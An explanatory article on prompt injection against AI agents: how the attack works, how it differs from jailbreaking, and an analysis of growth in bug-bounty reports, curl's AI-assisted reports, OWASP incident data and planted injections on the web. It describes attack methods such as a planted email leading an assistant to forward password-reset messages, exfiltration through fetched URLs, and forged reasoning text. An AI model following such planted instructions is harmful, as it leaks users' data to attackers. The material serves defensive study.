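# Prompt injection attacks on AI agents: how fast reports are growing and how many get fixed

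## What is prompt injection, and why are AI agents exposed to it?

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model makes it act against the intentions of its user or developer. The text can be a few ordinary sentences, and the damage depends on what the software around the model can do. An attack on a translation tool might be harmless, producing a poem about pirates instead of a translation. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, so an attack might make it send its user's files to a stranger.

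In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it in content that the model will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system uses a model to score each incoming CV. A candidate with no account on that system can still give the model an instruction by hiding a line in the CV that tells it to approve the CV.

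### How it differs from jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user, with no third party involved, to make a model break its own safety rules. For example, a user who wants a recipe for napalm might ask the model to play a grandmother who used to recite one. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. An attacker might email someone who uses an AI email assistant, with a message asking the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. A safety rule wouldn't catch this request, since a sales manager might ask for the same thing on any working day. Simon Willison, the software developer who named the attack, therefore warned in his running series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025) against buying a "prompt injection" filter trained on jailbreaks, which might block the napalm request but let the sales figures be sent.

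Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text, such as the developer's instructions, to untrusted text. An injection that overrides the developer's instructions can also be a jailbreak, because many chat products keep some of their safety rules in those instructions.

Much of the security industry uses the term more broadly. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, counts as prompt injection any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether an attacker or a legitimate user wrote it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Pillar Security, a security company, notes that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A count that follows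 OWASP's definition may therefore include many jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) separates the two, and its programme for reporting safety flaws accepts injections by third parties but excludes jailbreaks.

The boundary of prompt injection is also unclear in another way. In August 2026 Willison wrote about a coding agent compromised through a website, then accepted a reader's objection that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the site.

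### One sequence of tokens

The weakness comes from how a model receives its input. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the end and repeats.

In the earlier email assistant example, the deployer (the organisation that builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work) writes system instructions covering the assistant's purpose, its tools and how to call them. The user types a request, such as one for a summary of the morning's mail. The assistant's software joins the two texts into one sequence and feeds it to the model, which outputs a call to a tool that fetches new messages. The software runs the call and adds the full text of those messages to the end of the sequence. The model then continues from input that was partly written by whoever wrote the messages.

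Developers use role tags to label each part of the model's input as system instructions, user request, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Model providers, the companies that train and supply the models, train them to give system instructions the most authority and to treat tool output as information only. But the tags are themselves part of the input. A language model has no equivalent of an operating system's file permissions, which can block a program's access to a file whatever the program's text contains. It has only a trained tendency to give some parts of the input more weight than others, and an attacker can write text that works against that tendency.

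Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags affect the role a model internally assigns to text. They trained small classifiers, called role probes, to identify the role assigned to each token from the model's internal activations. They used the same web text wrapped in different tags as training data, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening in which every part was tagged as user text. The style of some passages overrode the tags, and text written like the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, at an average probability of 85%, against 2% for user text.

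The same confusion correlates with successful attacks. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts at exfiltration, which means sending private data out of a system to an attacker. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was 2% where the probes registered the least confusion of roles and 70% where they registered the most. Another of their tests gives stronger evidence of causation. They took attacks that imitated a model's reasoning and had a second model reword them, keeping the argument but removing the style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

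These tests used models from 2025, most of which already resisted plain injections. On one file-stealing task, plain injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against all but one model. Adding forged reasoning to the same injections raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%. Training against familiar attacks seems to protect models from those attacks, but it doesn't fix their confusion about roles.

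### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print something else, and GPT-3 followed it, even when the request included a warning about such tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after an older attack called SQL injection.

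Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless website builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed as a username into the middle of a command. An attacker can type a username containing a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by a command to delete the table of users. The database receives a single string and runs all of it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder for the name and sending the name separately, so the database treats everything the visitor typed as part of the name.

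Willison at first hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with two such fields, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) had already written in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

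David C attributes the difference to how each system works. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so it has no separate channel for data. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises builders to make attacks less likely to succeed, limit what a successful attack can do, and avoid using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

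This affects what "fixed" can mean. A developer who switches to parameterised queries removes the SQL injection flaw, but a vendor (any company that receives a vulnerability report about its AI product, whether or not it trained the model) can usually offer only a mitigation. A mitigation makes the reported attack less likely to succeed or less harmful, but may leave the flaw in place. Models also give different outputs on different runs, so a single retest in which the attack fails is weak evidence of a fix. Even a complete fix can take years to be widely adopted. According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare.

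### An email assistant and the lethal trifecta

In Goodside's examples, the hostile text came from the person using the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text is in content the model reads. The paper tested it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

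Greshake and colleagues listed other sources of injected instructions: web pages that an attacker pushes up the search rankings, code in public repositories, emails, images, and text that a user copies from a website into a chat. They also observed that an attacker might not need to script the attack in detail, since a model given a goal could work out some of the steps. More capable models make that easier. The more tools an agent has, the more damage an injection can do. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that hostile content can do more than bias a web agent's answers, because the agent also navigates pages and selects tools based on what it reads.

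One scenario in the 2023 paper was a personal assistant that can read email, access personal data and send messages. To attack it, someone emails the user a message that includes a passage falsely telling the assistant that the user wants certain mail forwarded. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant's software fetches the message and adds it to the sequence. The model continues from text that now includes a plausible request, so it calls the search tool to find, for example, password-reset messages. The results are added to the sequence, and the model calls the send tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. It may also write the summary the user asked for. The attacker doesn't need to break into the mailbox, because every tool call uses a permission that the user granted.

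In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) reduced such thefts to three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Attackers can easily steal data from an agent that combines them. The email assistant meets all three almost by definition, since an inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail.

This theft fails if any one of them is missing. If the assistant can open only a mailbox of public announcements, the model may still follow the attacker's instructions, but it will find nothing worth stealing. If the assistant reads only messages that the user wrote, the attacker's text never reaches the model, but few people would want such an assistant. If the assistant cannot send anything out, the model can search for the attacker but cannot deliver the result.

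Vendors have mostly responded by blocking the routes that attackers could use to get data out. Willison listed 17 cases of data-stealing prompt injections in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others between April 2023 and June 2025, and reported that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually in this way. After such a fix, the model could still follow an attacker's instructions but could no longer send out the data it found.

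An agent that cannot send messages can still leak data. A tool that loads an image or fetches a web page can include stolen text in the address it requests, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison also warned in 2023 of a fake error message that asks the user to copy a block of disguised data into the attacker's website. Suppliers also can't control which tools users combine when they assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, lets a user combine one supplier's tool for reading private files with another's for browsing the web.

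The trifecta covers only data theft, but an assistant that cannot send anything may still delete the inbox. In October 2025 Meta published an "Agents Rule of Two", which widened the third condition to include changing things as well as communicating. It advised giving an agent no more than two of the three properties in a session without supervision by a human or some other reliable check. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe", even though it can do harm without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

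### The life of a bug-bounty report

A researcher who finds an attack like the one on the email assistant can report it through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for its customers, publishes the stages a report goes through.

A submitted report starts out as "new". Where the customer uses HackerOne's triage service, the company's analysts check the report first. One of them, in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, describes pulling out the duplicates and the reports that need no action, and passing the valid ones to the customer's own team. Once that team has confirmed the flaw, the report becomes "triaged". A valid report is one that the programme has accepted as describing a real flaw within its rules, and the valid reports still open on a given date make up the backlog. The main states after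 validation, as HackerOne's *Report States* defines them, have different implications for whether anyone has fixed anything:

| State | Meaning | Is the flaw gone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triaged (open) | The flaw is real and awaits a fix | No |
| Retesting (open) | The vendor has made a fix and the researcher is checking it | Perhaps |
| Resolved (closed) | The attack no longer reproduces | Yes, as reported |
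| Informative (closed) | The information is valid but the vendor will not act, often because it accepts the risk | Not through this report |
| Duplicate (closed) | The vendor already knew, or one fix covers several reports | Depends on the original |
| Not applicable (closed) | The report shows no reproducible security issue | Nothing to fix |

A vendor can close a report as "informative" without fixing anything, so a small backlog does not mean that most reports were fixed. The label "resolved" is hard to apply to prompt injection, because it only makes sense for an attack that either reproduces or does not. HackerOne also asks researchers to file any bypass of a fix as a new report, so a reworded attack on the same weakness can be counted as a second flaw and later as a second fix.

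Whether a report counts as valid also depends on the programme. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* advises each customer to write its own list of what is in scope and to pay more for injections that expose private data. OpenAI accepts a third-party injection only if it works at least half the time. An attack that succeeds on four tries in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker who sent ten emails could expect about four to work.

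Some reports also lead to a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, but a valid report can easily end without one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the organisations that assign entries should do so for any vulnerability that is public or soon will be, even if no fix exists, so a CVE doesn't prove that the flaw was repaired. They may not base the decision solely on whether the product uses AI. The product's maker often gets to decide first. The rules call most strongly for publication when a flaw could cause significant harm or someone other than the maker has to act, but when a vendor changes a chatbot on its own servers, its customers may have nothing to install. On HackerOne's platform, HackerOne's customers have to request the entry themselves, through a feature available only on the enterprise tier, according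 to HackerOne's *CVE Requests*.

Figures on prompt injection may count different things. A report is a researcher's submission, and several reports can describe the same flaw. A vulnerability is the flaw itself, which the CVE Program defines as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attack attempt is an injection placed where a real system may read it, whether or not it works. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injections on 11,722 web pages. About 4,000 of those injections were meant to protect a site's own content from AI systems. In their tests, the highest rate at which models followed the injected instructions was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text.

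An incident is a recorded event in which a real system came under attack or caused harm, as opposed to a researcher's demonstration. An early one occurred the week Willison named the attack, when Twitter users took over a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot and got it to threaten the president. Readers adding up totals can confuse incidents with reports, because the AI Incident Database uses "report" to mean a published account of an incident. Its *Report 2093*, filed under that hijacking, is a copy of Willison's blog post.

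OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language models, based on practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard against injection, which means fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count could also be low because few people are attempting attacks.

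## How fast have bug-bounty reports grown, and why?

Bug-bounty reports depend less than incident counts on how many attackers are active, because companies pay researchers to look for flaws. But the number of reports rises when more companies offer bounties for AI flaws or more researchers look for them, even if the products are no easier to attack. Valid reports of prompt injection on HackerOne's platform rose 540% in a year. Much of that rise was probably due to more searching. HackerOne's later figures suggest that growth in AI reports slowed sharply the following year.

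### HackerOne's figures for 2025

The 540% figure comes from HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which compares July 2024 to June 2025 with the year before. Most of the figures below come from the same report. The dollar total for AI bounties comes from a news story about the report, *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (Knowles, 2025).

| Measure | Rise | Multiple | Level in 2024–25 | Implied level a year earlier |
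| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid prompt injection reports | 540% | 6.4 | Not published | Unknown |
| Valid AI reports of all kinds | 210% | 3.1 | Not published | Unknown |
| Programmes with AI in scope or with a valid AI report | 270% | 3.7 | 1,121 | About 300 |
| Bounties for valid AI reports | 339% | 4.4 | About $2.1 million | About $480,000 |
| Valid reports of all kinds | 7% | 1.07 | About 84,900 | About 79,000 |

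A 540% rise means 6.4 times as many reports, but HackerOne gave no count of prompt injection reports for either year. Its chart of AI reports by type is labeled "number of reports", but the only numbers on it are percentage changes. The press release announcing the results (HackerOne, 2025) also has only the percentage. The rise could have been from 5 reports to 32, or from 500 to 3,200.

If AI reports earned the platform's average bounty of $1,090, the $2.1 million total would pay for about 1,900 of them, a little over 2% of all valid reports and fewer than two per programme. This estimate is very rough. The true number could be higher, since some valid reports earn nothing, or lower, if AI flaws earn higher bounties than most. Prompt injection would account for only some of these reports. For comparison, HackerOne counted 13,197 valid reports of cross-site scripting, an old type of web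 flaw in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser, and 1,213 of SQL injection, 23% fewer than the year before.

Prompt injection reports also grew much faster than reports of other AI flaws. HackerOne sorted its AI reports into the ten categories of an OWASP list, and the changes in the other nine ranged from a 5% fall to a 233% rise. Prompt injection reports grew 6.4-fold while all valid AI reports grew 3.1-fold, so prompt injection's share of the total roughly doubled.

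Some of those reports may describe jailbreaks, which OWASP's definition allows. HackerOne attributed the rise to researchers targeting weaknesses in how models handle "user input", which doesn't suggest that it counted only attacks by third parties. The broader total of AI reports does include more than security flaws. HackerOne attributed 35% of the increase in that total to "AI safety" reports, on matters such as ethical misuse, and the other 65% to security flaws.

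HackerOne has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells bug-bounty programmes and AI testing. In March 2026, it launched a prompt injection testing service under a headline saying "AI vulnerabilities" had surged 540% (HackerOne, 2026). That figure applied only to prompt injection, while valid AI reports overall had risen 210%. The data was almost nine months old by then. HackerOne chooses which comparisons to publish, and nobody outside the company can check them without the counts, though this doesn't mean that it miscounted.

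### More programmes, or more reports per programme?

A programme's scope is the list of products that researchers may test. When a company adds its chatbot to the list, researchers can start reporting flaws that may have been there since launch. HackerOne found that programmes that had updated their scope in the previous six months received over four times as many submissions as those that had not updated it for more than 18 months. Some of that gap must be because busy programmes update their scope more often, but a wider scope also gives researchers more to report.

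In 2025, prompt injection reports rose to 6.4 times their earlier level and programmes to 3.7 times theirs. Dividing the first figure by the second roughly corrects for the added programmes and shows that reports per programme rose about 73%. If reports per programme had stayed the same, the added programmes alone would have produced a 270% rise in reports, half the 540% rise HackerOne reported.

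AI reports as a whole grew 3.1-fold while the number of programmes grew 3.7-fold, so AI reports per programme fell by about 16%. The growth in programmes was therefore more than enough to account for the growth in AI reports overall, but it accounts for only part of the growth in prompt injection reports.

Dividing by the growth in programmes may correct too much, because the 1,121 programmes include any that received a valid AI report, whether or not they had put AI in scope. A single accepted prompt injection report could therefore add a programme to the count, so the reports themselves caused part of that growth. HackerOne's press release described all 1,121 programmes as having AI in scope. Knowles instead described them as 1,121 new AI "assets", up 73%. The match with the 73% above looks like a coincidence. Both HackerOne documents give the figure as programmes, up 270%, so they are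 the better guide.

A later statement from HackerOne casts more doubt on the denominator, the number of AI programmes. Interviewed in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague said that the number of programmes with AI assets in scope had doubled in two years. If that number did not shrink in the second year, it at most doubled in the first. Prompt injection reports per programme would then have risen to at least 3.2 times their earlier level, instead of 1.73 times. Reports per programme rose either way, but the size of the rise depends heavily on what HackerOne counts as an AI programme.

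Reports per programme can rise without products becoming less secure, because companies may add AI features to an existing programme. A company that had one chatbot in 2024 might have had five AI features in 2025. Justin Gardner, a bug-bounty hunter on a panel described in HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, said that the integration of AI into the working logic of products had "just skyrocketed in the past year", and thought that many of the flaws came from that integration. It would also make more injections count as valid, since a programme is more likely to accept a report of leaked customer records than one of an embarrassing reply.

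Surveys suggest that companies have been deploying more AI. In March 2026, 94% of respondents told HackerOne (2026) that they were operating more AI and machine-learning systems than a year earlier. HackerOne used the survey to argue that companies need more testing, but deployment very likely did increase.

### Did the growth continue into 2026?

HackerOne's next edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. HackerOne (2026) reported in its public summary that valid AI reports had grown 222% in two years, to 3.22 times the starting level. In the previous edition, they were already at 3.1 times the level of the year to June 2024. If both editions start from that year, valid AI reports grew about 4% in the second year (3.22 / 3.1 ≈ 1.04).

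That would be a sharp slowdown after a year in which AI reports more than tripled. It would also be slower growth than on the platform as a whole, where valid reports of all kinds rose about 9%, from about 84,900 to 92,194.

The 4% figure depends on the two editions using the same baseline, which the summary doesn't specify. They seem to, since HackerOne labelled the year to June 2024 as "2024" in the earlier edition, and the later one compares 2024 with 2026 for its other two-year figures. But the programme numbers are a reason for caution, because a 270% rise in one year and a doubling over two can both be true under a single definition only if almost half of the programmes dropped out in the second year. More likely, HackerOne changed the definition or Sprague used a narrower one, and HackerOne may also have recounted AI reports. If a recount had cut the first year's growth to 100%, for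 example, the same two-year total would mean 61% growth in the second year.

The summary gives no figure for prompt injection, but it lists two-year growth for three other types of AI report: 557% for system prompt leakage, 455% for misinformation and 264% for improper output handling. If prompt injection reports had stayed at their 2025 level, their two-year growth would have been 540%, well above the figure for misinformation, and HackerOne would have had an obvious reason to mention it. If the three listed types grew fastest, prompt injection reports rose by no more than 264% since 2024, which would mean they fell by at least 43% in the second year. But HackerOne did not say these types grew fastest, so the omission may only reflect an editor's choice.

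A change in categories could also hide how reports changed. HackerOne's 2025 chart used an older version of OWASP's list, with categories such as "overreliance" and "model theft", while the 2026 summary uses names from OWASP's 2025 list. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, written by Manjesh S. for HackerOne, compares the two versions. Prompt injection is first on both, but the newer list adds system prompt leakage, replaces overreliance with misinformation, and renames "insecure output handling" to "improper output handling".

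The new category, system prompt leakage, matters most here. Researchers often obtain a system prompt (the developer's instructions) by injecting a request to reveal it. Someone sorting such a report under the older list would probably have had to choose between prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information, but can now file it under system prompt leakage. The count for prompt injection could therefore fall even if researchers kept submitting the same reports.

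The 557% figure calls for the same caution. The older list had no category for system prompt leakage, so HackerOne must either have reclassified its earlier reports or started from a year in which few reports could carry the label. The second method would almost guarantee a large percentage.

Other HackerOne figures for the same period show very fast growth, but probably not in AI flaws. HackerOne (2026) announced in April that submissions of all kinds had grown 76% year over year and reached a record in March. About a quarter proved exploitable, a share that had held steady. Exploitable submissions should therefore have grown by about 76% too, but valid reports rose only 9% over the full year to June.

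The most likely explanation is that the surge came late in the year and many of the reports were still waiting for validation in June. Payments fit this pattern. HackerOne's bounties rose about 10% over the full year, from $81 million to $89.1 million, but Sprague told Zorz that they were up 26% in the first half of 2026 and grew even faster in the third quarter.

Much of the increase seems to be in reports about ordinary software. According to HackerOne's summary, reports of flaws in source code tripled in a year. AI tools that read code are good at producing such reports, and they mostly find kinds of flaws that existed long before language models. A surge in bug-bounty reports during 2026 is therefore not by itself evidence of a surge in prompt injection.

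### More researchers and higher pay

Researchers also moved towards AI. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 19% of respondents said they tested AI or language models, up from 9% the year before. The 1,825 respondents had each submitted at least one valid report since June 2024. They could choose several kinds of target, and 96% tested web applications, so most of the 19% have added AI to their existing work.

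If the number of researchers on the platform stayed about the same, those figures imply that about 2.1 times as many people were testing AI. Valid AI reports rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, so each of these researchers would have found almost 50% more on average. Most of them seem to have wanted to learn prompt injection. HackerOne reported that 82% were developing this skill, although only 58% of surveyed researchers were learning about AI security at all. HackerOne calculated each percentage from the people who answered that item, so the 82% is presumably a share of those who answered a narrower question.

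Researchers learn to attack AI because more companies will pay for the flaws they find, and companies add AI to their programmes partly because researchers keep finding flaws in it. Treating researchers and programmes as separate causes and multiplying their effects would therefore be a mistake.

The average reward per valid AI report also rose by about 42%, as total AI bounties grew to 4.39 times their earlier level while valid AI reports grew to 3.1 times theirs. Companies may have raised their rates, or researchers may have found more serious flaws, which pay more under the same rates.

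HackerOne has some evidence that cutting bounties reduces the number of valid reports. It examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%, and compared valid reports in the twelve weeks before and after each cut. Valid reports fell in 73% of the programmes, and the average fall was 22%. Reports of critical flaws fell by half. HackerOne concluded that researchers lose interest when payouts fall, and advised its customers to keep their rewards competitive.

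HackerOne's business depends on bounty programmes, so it benefits from this advice, and its study leaves room for other explanations. It did not describe a comparison group of similar programmes that kept their rewards unchanged. A company might cut its bounties because a burst of reports has used up the budget, or when researchers have already found most of the easy flaws. In either case, reports would probably have fallen over the next twelve weeks anyway. Even if the cuts caused the decline, some researchers may have moved to other programmes, leaving the total number of reports on the platform much the same.

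Still, the study helps show how much pay could explain. If researchers respond to a rise as strongly as they did to a cut, and if every cut was only 20%, which makes the response look as strong as possible, a 42% increase in rewards would bring in about 46% more reports. That is substantial but far short of 210%, let alone 540%.

Higher pay may have had more influence on which flaws researchers looked for. Valid reports of all kinds rose only 7% in 2025, while cross-site scripting reports fell 14% and earned less in total than the year before. Some of the growth in prompt injection reports could come from researchers who would otherwise have looked for older types of flaws.

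### AI-written reports and the example of curl

Researchers now use AI to find flaws and write them up, which can increase the number of reports even if the products don't change. The best public record of this comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its reports concern ordinary software flaws, not prompt injection, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published details that HackerOne doesn't.

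In mid-2025, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) that curl was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% of them were AI "slop", text that looked like a security report but described nothing real, and only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg tried several remedies, including bans and public shaming, and then ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. The bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in almost seven years, according to the announcement on daniel.haxx.se.

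The junk reports then stopped, but the total number of reports grew faster than before. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate and confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost every report appeared to involve AI. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

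Two reports a week with 5% confirmed works out to about one real vulnerability every ten weeks, and seven a week with 15% confirmed works out to about one every week. Reports had risen to about three and a half times their mid-2025 level, while real vulnerabilities had risen about tenfold. Later in 2026, Stenberg reported on daniel.haxx.se that 81 vulnerabilities had been confirmed since January, almost as many as in the whole life of the bounty.

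In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg attributed the improvement in report quality to better tools. HackerOne, which handles curl's reports, had done "basically nothing new" that could explain it. When Stenberg asked developers from other projects, those from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend.

The curl case also adds context to HackerOne's study of bounty cuts. Curl removed its reward, and within months it was getting more valid reports than before. Better tools had made flaws so much easier to find that losing the reward seemed to have little effect on reporting.

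AI assistance is unlikely to explain most of the 540% rise in valid prompt injection reports. Because the figure excludes invalid reports, junk submissions can't have inflated it directly. AI could have raised it by helping researchers find more real flaws, but signs of that at other programmes appeared only after HackerOne's data ended in June 2025. Curl's share of valid reports was still falling then and didn't improve until the following spring. At Wordfence, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in WordPress software, submissions began to increase in October 2025. They had grown 453% since then, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026).

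Fully autonomous tools made little difference to the 2025 figures either. HackerOne counted a little over 560 valid reports from these "hackbots", less than 1% of the platform's total, and found that they were best at finding simple web flaws. About two thirds of surveyed researchers were already using AI or automation, but most often to write their reports. *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, an article by Williams, who contributed to the 2025 report, describes companies adding AI to their products as quickly as researchers add it to their work. The spread of AI products probably contributed more to the growth in prompt injection reports in 2025 than researchers' use of AI did.

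Nobody knows exactly what share of reports involve AI. Wordfence asks researchers to declare whether they used it, and the share who said they did rose from 16% in its first full week of tracking to about 66% by spring 2026. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers have no financial reason to lie. Curl tried a similar question when it was still fighting junk reports, but Stenberg told the Linux news site LWN that people admitted to using AI in only three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. A declared share is probably too low wherever researchers expect an honest answer to count against them.

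### Duplicates, labels and entry rules

AI tools also make it more likely that several people will report the same flaw, since they often run similar models on the same code. Stenberg noticed that curl was getting very detailed duplicate reports. Once curl announces a fix, other researchers feed the fix to their own models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

HackerOne counts only validated vulnerabilities in its totals, but it doesn't explain in its methodology notes how it treats duplicates. This matters more for prompt injection than for most flaws, because each rewording that gets around a fix can count as a new report.

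The standard for a valid report can also change. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg reported that the project had confirmed five of them, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was wrong. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference came from the scanner, which Stenberg thought labeled things as vulnerabilities far too readily, but the project had also raised its standard for accepting a minor flaw as a vulnerability. Under the old standard, it might have confirmed a higher share of the 45.

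A change in where reports are filed can affect the count even more. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If they send one to HackerOne anyway, curl closes it as "informative" and asks them to resubmit it on GitHub. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so most of curl's valid reports will disappear from HackerOne's count without any change in the flaws themselves.

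Other projects have restricted who may submit reports. The developers of Node.js, software for running JavaScript outside a browser, received over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than they could handle. They announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* that they would require a minimum "Signal", a HackerOne score that reflects a researcher's record. From February 2026, newcomers without a score could no longer submit through HackerOne and had to contact the team on Slack. Such a rule reduces junk reports, but it can also keep a newcomer's genuine discovery out of HackerOne's figures.

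## How often does prompt injection turn up outside bug bounties?

Bug-bounty totals depend on what programmes accept and where researchers file their findings. Outside those programmes, OWASP has compiled records of incidents, researchers have searched the web and GitHub for planted text, and security companies have tallied what their products detected. The searches turned up thousands of texts aimed at AI systems, but most are pranks, obstacles to scrapers or notes between a project's own agents. Attempts to steal data are rare in public places, but the evidence about private places, such as inboxes and company documents, is much weaker.

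### OWASP's incident records

OWASP based earlier editions of its list on practitioners' judgement alone. For the August 2026 edition, it also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. OWASP built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and the incident data one quarter. OWASP didn't want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners, but the data can still move a risk by a tier when it differs widely from the vote.

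Prompt injection ranked first in the practitioners' vote but outside the top ten in the incident data. The two rankings differed most on misinformation, meaning false output that someone or something relies on. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, so it rose from ninth place to seventh.

Some of these "incidents" may have harmed nobody, because vulnerability databases list flaws, which researchers often report before anyone has attacked them. OWASP's set mixes incidents that caused real harm with flaws that researchers discovered. It also misses many flaws that vendors fixed on their own servers without requesting a CVE.

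According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP uses the term "defense effect" for how security teams' work keeps the incident count low. Invicti, which sells security testing, concluded from the low counts that "the defenses are working".

This explanation could fit almost any count, because a high one would have shown that prompt injection was dangerous, while a low one supposedly shows that teams are holding it off. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the defence must come mostly from outside the model, such as limits on what an agent may do.

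The voters are also not neutral. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors alongside the list, including WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which sell protection for AI systems. People who defend against prompt injection for a living know it well, but they may rank it higher than others would.

The low count has at least three other possible explanations. One is that OWASP's classifiers may have sorted prompt injections under their consequences. The list's second risk is disclosure of sensitive information, and its third is excessive agency, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as damaging actions that follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated" model outputs. An email assistant that forwards private mail to an attacker fits both, and a short incident record might include the leak but not the message that caused it. Some misfiling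 is more likely because prompt injection is missing from the top ten even though OWASP defines it broadly enough to include jailbreaks, which should have raised the count.

Victims may also fail to notice an attack, and so never report it. When a prompt injection makes an assistant steal email, the logs show an ordinary search followed by an ordinary outgoing message.

The simplest possibility is that few people are trying these attacks. This is easier to check, because if strong defences were stopping the attacks, there should be many failed attempts, and others can find text that an attacker plants in a public place.

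### Planted text on the web

Khodayari and colleagues made the most thorough search of the web. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection by varying the verbs and nouns in known examples, then searched every page for each phrase. They also searched for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet.

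This produced 31,206 matches, many of them from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly by hand and partly by grouping near-identical cases. They kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system, rather than text that described or quoted one. This left 15,387 injections, about half of the matches.

Only 12,075 of those came from the 1.2 billion addresses in the Common Crawl sample. The researchers found the rest by searching Censys and Shodan for servers that matched their phrases, so those cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are. In the Common Crawl sample, injections appeared on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million, and on 285 hosts, about one in 87,000.

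The number of hosts is more informative than the number of pages, because a website can repeat one line on every page. One template, which asks for a story on some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections in the set.

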